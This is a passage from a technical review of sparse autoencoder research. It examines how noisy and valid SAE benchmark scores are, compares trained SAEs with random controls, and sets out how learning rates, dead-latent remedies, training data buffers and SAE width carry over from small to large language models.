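Spelling is a good example because a language model receives each token as a single unit, not as letters. It must learn the spelling from other evidence in its training text, and a small model may learn it for only some words. The absorption score partly allows for this by skipping tokens that the probe misclassifies. But the score then covers different words on different subject models, and the small model's set probably contains more of the easy ones.

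The denominator in SCR is the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the biased classifier's, which is small when the model represents a concept weakly. Suppose the biased classifier starts at 60% accuracy and the oracle reaches 95%. A gain of 7 percentage points then scores 0.2. If the small model represents professions so poorly that the oracle reaches only 70%, the same gain scores 0.7, and one percentage point of noise in the accuracy moves the score by 0.1 instead of 0.03.

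SAEBench's unlearning test requires even more of the subject model. Evaluators find latents that are active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. The model should then fail biology questions while still answering unrelated ones. The test counts only questions that the original model answers correctly in every ordering of the answer options, since a model can't lose knowledge it never had. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, and a model the size of Pythia-160M probably wouldn't do well enough on any. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that weak concepts also explain why their concept-based comparisons gave different results on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

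A researcher can check for this problem before training any SAE by training an ordinary probe on the raw activations. If a probe with access to all d numbers can't detect the concept, scoring SAEs on it is pointless. If the probe succeeds, its accuracy is a reference for judging the SAE's latents.

However, accuracy above chance is too weak a standard for success. Karvonen and colleagues compared Pythia-1B with a copy that had its initial random weights. Probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model has learned nothing about professions or languages, but its activations still depend on which tokens are in the text, which is often enough to recognise French or Python code. So most of the accuracy above 50% did not require training the subject model. The concepts most worth keeping in a comparison of designs are those on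 which probes do clearly better with the trained small model than with its random copy.

### How much of a score is noise

Even if the small model represents every concept in the test, a score may vary too much to tell two designs apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench's main quality scores and sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing.

The simplest check was to evaluate the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Any variation must then come from the score. If the five results have standard deviation s, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

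$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 95% level. The factor of √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the t value (2.78) allows for estimating s from only five runs. The table gives this threshold for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents and, by applying the same formula to Chanin's standard deviations, for an SAE on GPT-2 small.

| Score | Gemma-2-2B: mean | Smallest reliable difference | GPT-2 small: mean | Smallest reliable difference |
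|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.690 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.700 | 0.024 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.822 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.868 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | not available | not available |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| SCR, top 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.222 | 0.24 |
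| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.024 |

For TPP with 50 latents on Gemma, a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high for a single comparison to be meaningful. For SCR with 500 latents on GPT-2 small, the required difference is larger than the score. Apart from that case, scores are no noisier on GPT-2 small than on Gemma. RAVEL has no entry because SAEBench's version only has data for Gemma-2-2B, so researchers using a smaller model would have to build a new test set.

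Evaluating each SAE with five seeds and averaging the scores cuts the threshold by more than half. The repeats are quick, since sparse probing took Karvonen and colleagues only about three minutes per SAE on a consumer GPU. Repeating the evaluation doesn't remove the variation between SAEs trained from different starting weights, and averaging that out requires more training runs.

A score can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this with 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations made from known features, and ranked the SAEs by how well their output directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing with one latent gave a fairly similar ranking (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). TPP with 10 latents was uncorrelated with the true ranking (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64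 with 500, which means that with 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Even with 10 latents, SCR gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

SCR's agreement also depended on the synthetic data. It was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more than usual, and −0.10 when features were active 1.5 times as often. Both figures are imprecise because each comes from only five SAEs. But if whether a score is valid depends on how often features are active, a score that works on a small subject model could fail on a larger one, even if both models represent every concept in the test.

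Chanin then tracked the scores of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Each SAE had 50 or 100 active latents. A useful score should generally rise as an SAE trains, but TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four. SCR with 10 latents, the usual setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A researcher who used SCR to decide how long to train could therefore choose an undertrained SAE.

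The hardest test was also the closest to ordinary tuning. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the versions, meaning that differences between versions accounted for more than a fifth of the score's variance. The rest came from training seeds and fluctuations during training. Four of the seven were basic measures: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of live latents. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. On SCR with 10 latents, a different version scored best for each seed, though this would happen 38% of the time if the best version were random.

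The four versions may have been about equally good, in which case a sensible score should not separate them. Mean squared error ranked them in the same order for every seed, so they did differ, but the difference may have mattered little for the latents. The test also used only Gemma-2-2B, so it doesn't show that exactly seven scores would work on Pythia-160M.

### Why sae-probes did best

sae-probes asks the same question as ordinary sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five. The datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and they vary a lot in how much they can tell apart. On one of them every method in a comparison scores at least 0.99, while on another the scores range from 0.55 to 0.86. With only five datasets, the result depends heavily on which five they are.

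Averaging over more datasets also reduces noise. If the errors were independent, going from five datasets to 113 would divide the noise by √(113/5), or about 4.8. In Chanin's results, the smallest reliable difference for one latent fell by a factor of about nine, from 0.035 to 0.004. The rest of the improvement probably comes from how sae-probes fits its classifiers. It uses cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights) for each task, so the result depends less on one fixed setting.

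Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP altogether. That seems right for choosing between similar designs, but sae-probes can't simply replace them, because it never uses the SAE's decoder. Chanin showed this with two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope SAE, one with its output directions shuffled among the latents and the other with random weights and a threshold that kept L0 the same.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled output directions | Random weights |
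|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruins the reconstruction but leaves the probing and automated interpretability scores unchanged. SCR and TPP detect the damage, although they rank working SAEs poorly. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". Its probing scores are much further above chance, so a reader who saw only the probing score of 0.745 might mistake it for a weak but useful SAE.

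### SAEs with random parts

An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them, even though reconstruction was the measure that did best in Chanin's noise tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Each SAE had the correct width and L0. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%.

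On real models there are no known features to check against, so they compared normal SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. In one control, the output directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder trained. In another, the encoder directions were random and fixed. In a third, the output directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, were:

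| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Output directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Output directions random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the control whose output directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the controls match fully trained SAEs is a little too strong, because no single control comes close on every score. The control that matches on RAVEL is well behind on probing, while another nearly matches on one-latent probing but is far behind on RAVEL. Across three layers in two subject models, the fully trained SAE was significantly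 better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two SAEs were equal.

The best-performing control is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these latents can still learn a lot. However, raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the reachable cosine from 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the one-latent probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. An SAE whose output directions are largely random does seem able to get most of the score on these two tests.

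### SAEs on random subject models

Researchers can also randomise the subject model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs trained on random models scored about as well as those trained on the original models, for both reconstruction and automated interpretability.

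The latents differed, though, because most of those on a random model responded to one word or a few. One, for example, was active on "trainers" whether the text was about shoes or tennis clubs. Such a latent is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but not in those of random models.

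Automated interpretability, then, mostly rewards latents that are easy to describe, whether or not the subject model had to learn anything to produce them. Scores that use labelled concepts are better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. When Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, the trained model's SAEs scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. TPP was higher on the random model, but they warn against reading much into that because the random model's probes started from a much lower accuracy.

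### When a random control nearly matches

Comparing a trained SAE with one that has random parts tests how much a score depends on what the SAE learned. Comparing an SAE on a trained model with one on a random model tests how much the score depends on what the subject model learned. If the random version scores nearly as well in either comparison, a high score on a small model proves only that the design reaches a level possible without that learning. The design may still be good, because a good SAE and a poor one could both get that score.

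For choosing a design, the gap between the trained SAE's score and the control's matters more than the score itself. In Korznikov and colleagues' results for one-latent probing, the fully trained SAE scored 0.721 and the one with fixed random output directions scored 0.692, a gap of 0.029. Chanin's smallest reliable difference for that score is 0.035. The two figures come from different SAEs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evaluating each SAE once isn't enough to reliably distinguish a trained SAE from one with random output directions. There is little chance of distinguishing two trained designs that differ by less. With five latents the gap grows to 0.052, more than four times Chanin's threshold of 0.012. But the fully trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.025 over three seeds, so a researcher would still need several training runs of each design.

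Even a score that passes the control on a small model can be a much weaker measure of what a larger model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability separated trained from random models better on Pythia-70M than on Pythia-6.9B. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear separation on one-layer models. A researcher who validated this score on a small model could therefore trust it too much on a large one.

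## Learning rate, stability and training data

Few researchers have tuned the same training setting separately on a small and a large subject model. For several settings, the best available evidence is one team's explanation of why it used different values on two models.

### The learning rate and SAE width

If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable and the error may blow up. If it is too low, the run ends before the SAE has finished learning. Gao and colleagues, who extrapolated their learning rates from small sweeps, found that the largest rate at which training still converges falls with the square root of the width:

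$$\eta_{\max}(n) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Going from n = 2^14 (16,384 latents) to n = 2^20 (about a million) multiplies the width by 64, so the learning rate should fall by a factor of √64, or 8. If 0.0003 is the right learning rate for the narrow SAE, the wide one's should be 0.0000375. This may also help explain why Gadgil and colleagues could reuse their GELU-1L learning rate on larger models, since they kept the width about the same.

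The rule gives the largest learning rate that works, and the best rate may be lower. Gao and colleagues trained some SAEs to reach the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, and others to convergence, meaning until the error stopped falling. The best rate for training to convergence was about four times lower. Someone who tunes with short runs at 2^14 latents, then trains 2^20 latents to convergence, would therefore need to divide the rate by about 32, which combines a factor of 8 for the greater width and 4 for training to convergence.

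Batch size, the number of tokens in each update, also complicates the comparison. Earlier work mostly used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 131,072 to spread the work over many GPUs. On GPT-2 small, SAEs with different batch sizes converged to about the same error when the other settings suited the batch size, but batch size made a substantial difference for a fixed amount of compute. A learning rate tuned with small batches on one GPU may therefore not suit a large run on hundreds of GPUs, even if the subject model stays the same.

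The learning rate therefore has to be rescaled when the width changes. The exponent in the scaling rule is only approximate, because the sweeps were coarse and the fits were noisy, especially on GPT-4. The rule gives the ratio between the learning rates for two widths on one subject model, so it can't be used to find the rate for the first width on a new model.

### Learning-rate transfer in ordinary networks

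A theory exists for how the learning rate should change with size in ordinary networks. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) defines μP, the scheme introduced earlier, by three quantities whose typical size must stay constant as a network gets wider: a layer's outputs, the gradients with respect to its inputs, and the change in its outputs during training.

Wider layers need a smaller learning rate. Each output of a layer is a sum over m inputs, where m is the layer's width. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. These movements tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and the output changes by about mη. To keep that change constant across widths, η must be proportional to 1/m.

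Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, measured what happens with and without this correction. In a pure transformer without μP, the best learning rate was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024. With μP, the best rate before rescaling was 1.0 at all three widths. They also tested models that combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which carry information along a text in a running state instead of using attention. The best rate again stayed at 1.0, and the transfer gap, which is the regret divided by the best achievable loss, was close to zero. (Neighbouring rates in the sweep differed by a factor of about three, so a gap of zero means that the same grid point won.)

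μP worked even though state-space blocks break some of its assumptions. A version derived specifically for state-space models worked less well, and its best learning rate drifted with width in all six architectures that contained such blocks. A derivation can therefore suggest a rule, but the rule still needs testing with the intended optimiser and sizes.

Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a positive constant as width grows. The proof covers networks of many layers without nonlinear steps, trained by plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset. Without μP, the best rate shrinks towards zero. After one training step, the limit under μP is

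$$\eta_\infty = \frac{m}{L} \cdot \frac{y^{\top} K y}{\lVert K y \rVert^2}$$

Here m is the number of training examples, L the number of trained layers and y the list of target outputs. K is a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, each divided by the input dimension. The formula depends on the data but not on the network's width. Doubling every input while keeping the targets fixed quadruples K and reduces the best learning rate to a quarter of its previous value.

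At very large scale, μP has done less well. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared it with simply fitting a formula to the best rates found on models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For N parameters and D training tokens, the fit was

$$\eta \propto N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

Models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens, did clearly better on exam-style tests with the fitted learning rate than with the μP rate. The fitted formula divides the rate by about 2.2 when the number of training tokens increases tenfold. The direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that SAEs need a lower rate when they train to convergence.

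### Is there a version for SAEs?

*Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a blog post, works out how to scale the starting weights and learning rate of a JumpReLU SAE as its number of latents grows and the subject model stays the same. There seems to be no published derivation for a change of subject model, which also changes the activation dimension and the activations themselves. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* doesn't provide one, because it deals with networks in which many weights are zero, whereas an SAE has dense weights and sparse activations.

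The difference matters because μP's argument depends on how many terms each sum contains. In an SAE, the encoder computes each latent's score by summing over the d numbers in the activation. The decoder sums over the active latents, and with TopK there are k of those however wide the SAE is. Neither sum gets longer when n grows and k stays fixed, so μP's argument gives no reason to lower the learning rate with n. Gao and colleagues' 1/√n scaling must therefore have another explanation, perhaps how latents compete to be active or how rarely each one receives a gradient.

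A rough calculation suggests lowering the learning rate as d grows. If Adam moves each of the d entries of a unit-length direction by η, one step moves the direction by about η√d. Keeping that movement constant requires η to be proportional to 1/√d, so going from Pythia-70M (d = 512) to Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096) would lower the rate by a factor of 2.8. This is only a conjecture, but testing it by sweeping the learning rate at the same n and k on several Pythia models would take little compute.

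Even a correct formula for how the learning rate depends on d and n would not account for the training data. Seo and colleagues point out that the learning-rate transfer μP is meant to provide applies to a fixed dataset, and they make no claim about the best rate on a different one. An SAE trains on the subject model's activations, so changing the subject model changes the dataset, even if the activations are rescaled.

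The evidence supports a rule for changing the learning rate with n on one subject model. When the subject model changes, the small model's rate is a reasonable centre for a short sweep on the target. Trying three or four rates, spaced by factors of two or three, should show whether the best rate has moved far.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient vector whenever its length exceeds a set limit, so a single bad batch can't throw the weights far off. Gao and colleagues found clipping necessary on GPT-4, where training otherwise became unstable and diverged at higher learning rates. Clipping affected the error they could reach with a given amount of compute, but not the error at convergence. They didn't use it on GPT-2 small.

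A researcher who kept only the settings that helped on GPT-2 small might therefore leave out clipping and see the GPT-4 run diverge. Clipping takes almost no extra compute, so the researcher can easily use it in the small runs too, which lets them sweep learning rates under the same conditions as the final run.

The larger subject model may not have caused the instability. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, describes a recipe that always clips gradients to a norm of 1. The team noticed that wider SAEs have higher error at the start of training, and thought that better starting weights might make clipping unnecessary. If width is the cause, a very wide SAE on a small model would show the same instability.

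A gradient-clipping limit of 1 may be stricter on one model than on another, because the size of the gradients depends on how activations are scaled. Anthropic's recipe rescales activations to an average length of √d. The SAE's errors and latent values both tend to grow with √d, so the decoder gradient, which is a product of the two, grows roughly with d. Gradients would therefore be about eight times larger at d = 4,096 than at d = 512, and clipping would take effect more often. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling every activation to length one. With any other scaling, it's worth logging how often clipping takes effect on each model.

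Some other failures only appeared in very large runs and would have been hard to predict from a small model. Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, when it divides by the size of the gradient, and this constant noticeably changes the updates if the gradients are tiny. Gao and colleagues set it to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments, and lower for some of their largest runs to be safe. The extra loss term they used against dead latents also very occasionally returned an invalid number at large scale, so they set the term to zero when that happened.

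### Dead latents

A latent that is never active adds nothing to the reconstruction, so changing its weights slightly doesn't change the error. It therefore gets no gradient from the main loss and usually stays dead. The problem is worse in wider SAEs because, for a fixed k, each latent is active less often on average. With k = 32, the average latent is active on one token in 512 in an SAE with 2^14 latents, but only one in about 33,000 in an SAE with 2^20, where many latents never become useful.

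One of the two remedies Gao and colleagues relied on is tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. A latent that responds to a pattern therefore starts out adding roughly the same pattern to the reconstruction. The two directions can separate during training.

The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Let e = x − x̂ be what the SAE failed to reconstruct. AuxK takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to produce an estimate ê of the missing part. The full loss is

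$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

with α usually 1/32, so the dead latents have a gradient again. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training the SAE.

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies for dead latents, AuxK and tied initialisation, by training SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. Without either remedy, up to 90% of the latents died. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. They used both remedies for their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, in which only 7% of the latents died.

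This was a good use of a small subject model. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the test SAEs had about 2,700 latents per dimension, far more than normal for such a model. Dead latents are mainly a problem of width, so this extreme ratio reproduced the problem with moderate compute. AuxK's settings also seem easy to carry over. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents AuxK uses to a power of two near half the activation dimension and kept α roughly constant. They found that training was not very sensitive to either.

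However, they didn't report a GPT-4 run of that size without the remedies. The 7% result therefore shows that the recipe worked on a large model, but not how much AuxK and tied initialisation each contributed there.

### Ghost grads, a remedy that didn't carry over

AuxK resembles an older method whose benefits didn't carry over. In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost grads as an improvement on resampling, the practice of resetting dead latents during training. The method also trains dead latents on the SAE's remaining error, in these steps:

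1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the part of the activation that it missed.
2. Run it again with only the latents that have been inactive for 2 million tokens, replacing ReLU with an exponential function so that every one of them is active and has a gradient.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the missing part, and measure how far it is from that part.
4. Rescale this error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

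SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute needed to train the SAE, but this seemed worthwhile because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

In February, Anthropic reported that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team also found a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss slightly worse, so part of the benefit had come from the bug. The team said it didn't understand well when or why the method helped.

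In March, Anthropic wrote that after bug fixes and other changes to training, several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. It also added notes to its January and February posts saying that its views on ghost grads had changed and referring readers to the March update. By April, Anthropic had dropped both ghost grads and resampling, since neither lowered the loss, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

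Changes to the training recipe are a likelier explanation than model size for why ghost grads helped on small models but not on large ones. The rest of the recipe changed over the same months, and ghost grads were unnecessary with the new recipe even on small models. They probably compensated for faults in the original training method that did the most damage in the one-layer experiments. A remedy's benefit depends on what else is in the recipe, so a researcher should test it again whenever the recipe or the subject model changes.

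Anthropic's team had used the April recipe with up to several million latents and on transformers of various sizes. But in the 34-million-latent SAE that the same team published a month later, using mostly the same method, 65% of the latents were dead. A low share of dead latents at one width is therefore weak evidence that the share will stay low at a much greater width.

### How long to train

A wider SAE needs more training tokens. Gao and colleagues measured how many it took for the error to stop falling, and fitted

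$$T_{\text{conv}} \propto n^{0.6} \ \text{(GPT-2 small)}, \qquad T_{\text{conv}} \propto n^{0.65} \ \text{(GPT-4)}$$

For a 64-fold increase in width, these exponents multiply the number of training tokens needed by 64^0.6 ≈ 12 and 64^0.65 ≈ 15. Someone who used the exponent from GPT-2 small to plan a GPT-4 run would therefore train on about a fifth too few tokens, assuming they knew how many a narrow SAE on GPT-4 needs. That is a small error for an extrapolation over such a range. The difference between the exponents may not be real, because the number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate and the sweeps were coarse.

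Training compute rises much faster than the number of tokens, because each token also takes more compute. If compute per token is proportional to n, training the SAE to convergence takes about 64 × 12, or 770, times as much compute on GPT-2 small and about 950 times as much on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' improved code for sparse operations reduces the compute per token but doesn't remove the dependence on n. They didn't have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

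The formula can't hold at every width. If k stays fixed, the average latent is active on Tk/n of the T training tokens, so when n grows 64-fold and T only 12-fold, it gets about a fifth as many examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues note that, at some width, this trend would leave each latent with almost no examples.

The exponent for training length roughly transfers to the target model. Because the number of tokens doesn't transfer, finding it requires training at least one SAE to convergence on that model. This SAE can be narrow.

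### How many distinct activations

One can train on a billion tokens by storing a smaller set of activations, called a buffer, and going through it several times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) studied how small the buffer can be.

Repeating activations can't help an SAE learn a feature that never occurs in the buffer. If tokens were independent and a feature occurred on a fraction p of them, a buffer of U activations would miss it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, this probability is 14% with 20 million activations and about one in 10 million with 160 million. Real tokens come in connected passages, so the chances of missing a feature are higher.

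Koriagin and colleagues ran their main experiment on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32. They trained four widths for three lengths of time and tried eight buffer sizes for each combination, for a total of 96 runs. They used the smallest buffer 128 times, while the largest held enough activations to avoid any repetition. Within each combination, every SAE trained on the same total number of activations, T, so only the variety of activations differed.

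To describe the results, they adapted a formula from work on language models that train repeatedly on the same text. Let r = T/U − 1 be the number of repeats after the first pass. The formula assumes that the value of a repeat falls exponentially compared with fresh data. Adding up the passes gives an effective number of activations:

$$T_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r^*\left(1 - e^{-r/r^*}\right)\right]$$

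The constant r* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A repeat is almost as good as new data when the number of repeats, r, is much smaller than r*, but further repeats add almost nothing once r is much larger. However many times the buffer is repeated, it is equivalent to at most 1 + r* times its size in new data.

Wider SAEs get less out of repetition. With n in thousands and T_eff in millions, the fitted law is

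$$r^* = 103.3\, n^{-0.526}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 0.760 - 0.328\, n^{-0.486} - 0.440\, T_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

This makes r* about 24 for 16,000 latents and about 8 for 128,000. An SAE with 32,000 latents that trains on the same 40 million activations 32 times processes 1.28 billion activations in total. By the formula, this is equivalent to training on about 600 million fresh activations. But the last term of the law is already small by then, so the predicted drop in explained variance is only 0.006, and the measured drop was below 0.005.

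The next table gives the smallest buffer, in millions of activations, that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance for each combination.

| Total training activations | 16,000 latents | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 640 million | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 1.28 billion | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

In the longest runs, the necessary buffer is about 1,200 distinct activations per latent, so it doubles whenever the width doubles. Once a run is long enough for the width, training for longer doesn't require a larger buffer. For the narrowest SAE, training on 1.28 billion activations requires a buffer of 153 GiB, compared with 9.5 TiB for storing every activation once.

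Each buffer size is twice the one before, so the true thresholds could be quite a bit lower than those in the table. They also depend on the tolerance. At 640 million training activations, accepting a loss of 0.01 halves the required buffer for three of the four widths, and allowing only 0.0025 doubles it for three of the four. Koriagin and colleagues ran each combination only once, but explained variance varies so little between seeds that one run is probably enough to detect differences of 0.005.

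### Does the replay law hold on other models?

Koriagin and colleagues ran the full grid on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. To test other models, they trained SAEs with 32,000 latents on middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using 1.28 billion activations for each. On all three models, explained variance rose with buffer size and then levelled off. The best explained variance was lower on the largest model (0.743) than on the smallest (0.796), but the curves had a similar shape. The pattern also held on two more layers of Llama.

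The fitted law matched these extra curves to within 0.001, but only after Koriagin and colleagues adjusted its height and scale for each one. Matching eight points per curve after those adjustments isn't a demanding test. Every check used the same width, so none shows that the necessary buffer doubles with width on Qwen as it does on Llama. The Qwen runs also used TopK instead of BatchTopK, but that probably matters little, because on Llama, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all levelled off at 40 million activations when trained on 640 million.

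On Llama, the buffer size needed depended on the type of text. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training activations, Python code needed a buffer of 40 million activations and mathematical text needed 80 million. The general pattern transfers, and a buffer of 1,200 activations per latent is a sensible starting point, but this figure could easily be off by a factor of two on a new model.

Replay also strengthens the earlier argument for storing the target model's activations and experimenting on them directly. By the same estimates, training one SAE with about 65,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B takes a third as much compute with 80 million stored activations as with 1.28 billion fresh ones.

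### When good reconstruction comes too early

Koriagin and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and varied how much of it was repetition. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead varied the number of activations and never repeated any. They trained four SAE architectures on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using about 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations.

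In the main comparisons, on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million activations scored almost as well on loss recovered as those trained on 500 million, and SAEs trained on only 5 million scored modestly worse. Accuracy on one-latent sparse probing hardly changed. More data did not consistently improve automated interpretability, absorption or RAVEL scores, which rose in some configurations and fell in others. Some of this may reflect the metrics more than the SAEs, since loss recovered is a lenient measure.

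The latents were less settled than the reconstruction scores. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent of an SAE trained on less data with one in the SAE trained on 500 million activations, and counted a strict match only when the two closely agreed. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% after 5 million activations to 29% after 50 million, while the reconstruction scores barely changed. It isn't clear how high this share could go, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learn substantially different latents.

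Their theoretical analysis helps explain why more data may not be enough. They prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it end up with the same latents as the data grows, provided that training finds the best solution and that there is only one, apart from the order of the latents. If several different sets of latents reconstruct the activations equally well, two SAEs can both reconstruct them very well and still have different latents.

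In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found a similar delay by following SAEs through training. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. At that point, SAEs with different random seeds agreed no better than random directions would. For TopK SAEs, agreement then rose for more than a thousand passes. Liu also found the delay on Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

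The delay appears on models from a toy transformer to Gemma-2-2B, so a researcher should expect it on a larger target as well. Experiments on a small model can show, with little compute, that reconstruction is a poor guide to when the latents have settled. But a researcher who wants to study individual latents has to find the right stopping point on the target itself, for example by training two SAEs with different seeds and measuring how many of their latents match as training goes on.

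## Width and sparsity as the subject model grows

A larger subject model may have more features and use more of them on each token, so a width of 16,384 or an L0 of 32 that suits a small model may be wrong for the larger one. Researchers have a good formula for how width and L0 affect reconstruction error on one model, but only rough guidance for adjusting them from one model to another.

### A joint law for width and L0

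Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths and values of k on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the variance. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width, so it is a floor under the error.

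At k = 32, ln k is 3.47 and the law simplifies to

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

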